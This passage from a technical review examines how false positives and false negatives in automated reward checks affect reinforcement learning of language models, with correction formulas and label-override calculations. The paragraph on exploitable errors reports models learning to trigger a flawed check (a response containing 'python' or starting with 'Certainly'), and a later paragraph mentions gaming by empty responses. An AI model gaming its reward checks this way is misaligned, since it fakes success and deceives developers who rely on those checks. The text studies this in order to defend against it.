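For other tasks, the most extensive comparison is *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which covers 58 studies. It distinguishes a check's false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts, from its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects.

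| Check | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on partly synthetic test sets | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Rules that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, as Tao and colleagues also found. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of these errors to differences in language, formatting and notation. The error rate also depends on software settings. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in equivalent forms.

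Tests of computer code tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests in MBPP, a set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests had also rejected some correct ones.

### What these errors do to training

Let f be the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. A wrong response then earns an average reward of f and a correct one earns 1 − n. The difference is

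J = 1 − f − n.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so learning depends on J, the average reward for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. With the language model in the table, correct answers earn 0.84 on average and wrong ones 0.34, so J is 0.50. With the rules, J is 0.90.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if errors are random, the model improves when J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect check. It learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. The kind of error also matters. In code-generation experiments with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a perfect check.

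*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the theoretical prediction that more training makes up for the slower learning. With two small Qwen models on school mathematics, the gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. Gupta and Joshi point out that the theory assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, noisy rewards can lower the final accuracy as well as slow the training.

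Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a check accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct check. When the trigger was instead starting a response with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The size of the drop depended on how much the trigger raised a response's reward and how often the model already produced it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. If a trigger is rare at first, the measured false-positive rate can be close to zero and J close to 1 when training begins, so the developer would not detect the problem from either figure.

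By contrast, wrong results that a model can't exploit may do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates and the errors are random, a simple correction removes their average effect:

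corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − n).

With the language model's rates from the table, a pass earns a corrected reward of 1.32 and a fail earns −0.67. Correct responses pass 83.8% of the time, so their rewards average 1, and wrong ones pass 33.6% of the time, so theirs average 0. The correction uses the same idea as robust DPO and has the same weakness, since the corrected rewards become very large when J is close to zero. In GRPO, developers have to apply the correction after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Otherwise, subtracting the average removes f and the division removes J, so the correction has no effect.

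The error rates must be estimated. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a single pair of rates from a small labelled set. Another method that Gupta and Joshi review needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small language model. When the checker rejected certain answer formats, this method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

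These corrections assume that every correct response is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong one equally likely to be accepted. When a dataset's reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, the second method failed even when it used the true error rates. Neither method has been tested on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

Improving the check can work about as well. *TinyV* uses a small language model to re-examine only the answers that the rules reject. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

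### When overriding adds wrong labels

These error rates also help decide when a check should override a human preference label. In the earlier calculations, the rater and the check each chose one of the two responses and erred independently. Under those conditions, overriding the rater increases the number of wrong labels whenever the rater is more accurate than the check.

Those calculations don't quite apply to instruction checks, because a check judges each response separately. If both responses follow the instruction, a perfect check passes both and ranks neither higher. If the check wrongly rejects one, it ranks the other higher, and about half the time the rejected response will be the one the rater chose.

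In a hypothetical set of 1,000 response pairs, 200 have exactly one response that follows the instruction, and that response is better. Both responses follow it in 700 pairs, and neither does in 100. Raters are assumed to be equally accurate in all three groups. The audit by Bonás and colleagues found no false positives, but 8 of the 47 rejections it examined were wrong. That fraction is not the false-negative rate, because they deliberately sampled almost as many failures as passes. In this example, 80% of responses follow the instruction, so the audit's figures imply a false-negative rate of about 5%.

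If raters are right 80% of the time, the check contradicts them on about 71 pairs:

- In the 200 pairs where one response follows the instruction, the check identifies it 190 times. It contradicts the rater in 38 of these, and the rater is wrong every time.
- In the 700 pairs where both follow it, the check wrongly rejects exactly one response about 67 times. It contradicts the rater in about 33 of these, and the rater is right in about 27.

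Overriding all 71 labels would correct about 45 wrong labels and make about 27 correct ones wrong, leaving 18 fewer wrong labels. The next table repeats the calculation for other raters and for a check with the language model's error rates on MATH-500. The calculation uses assumed rater accuracies and treats errors on the two responses as independent.

| Rater accuracy | Instruction check: contradicted raters who were right | Instruction check: change in wrong labels | Language model: contradicted raters who were right | Language model: change in wrong labels |
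|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26% | −44 | 57% | +21 |
| 80% | 37% | −18 | 69% | +57 |
| 90% | 57% | +8 | 83% | +93 |

Overriding raters' labels with the instruction check reduces wrong labels only if raters are right less than 87% of the time. For the language model, the break-even point is 64%.

A developer who tests the language model only on pairs where exactly one response is correct could easily miss this. When the model prefers one response in these pairs, it is right 91% of the time, which looks far better than a rater who is right 70% of the time. Most of the harm comes from the other pairs, where the model should have had no preference.

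The instruction check's passes are reliable, so a developer only needs to re-examine the responses it rejects. Catching half of the wrong rejections would raise the break-even point from 87% to 93%.

Gaming lowers the break-even point even if the check's error rates stay the same. Suppose in a fifth of the 200 pairs, the response that follows the instruction is as empty as the list of musical terms, so the other response is better. The break-even point then falls from 87% to 72%, and overriding raters who are right 80% of the time would add about 20 wrong labels instead of removing 18.
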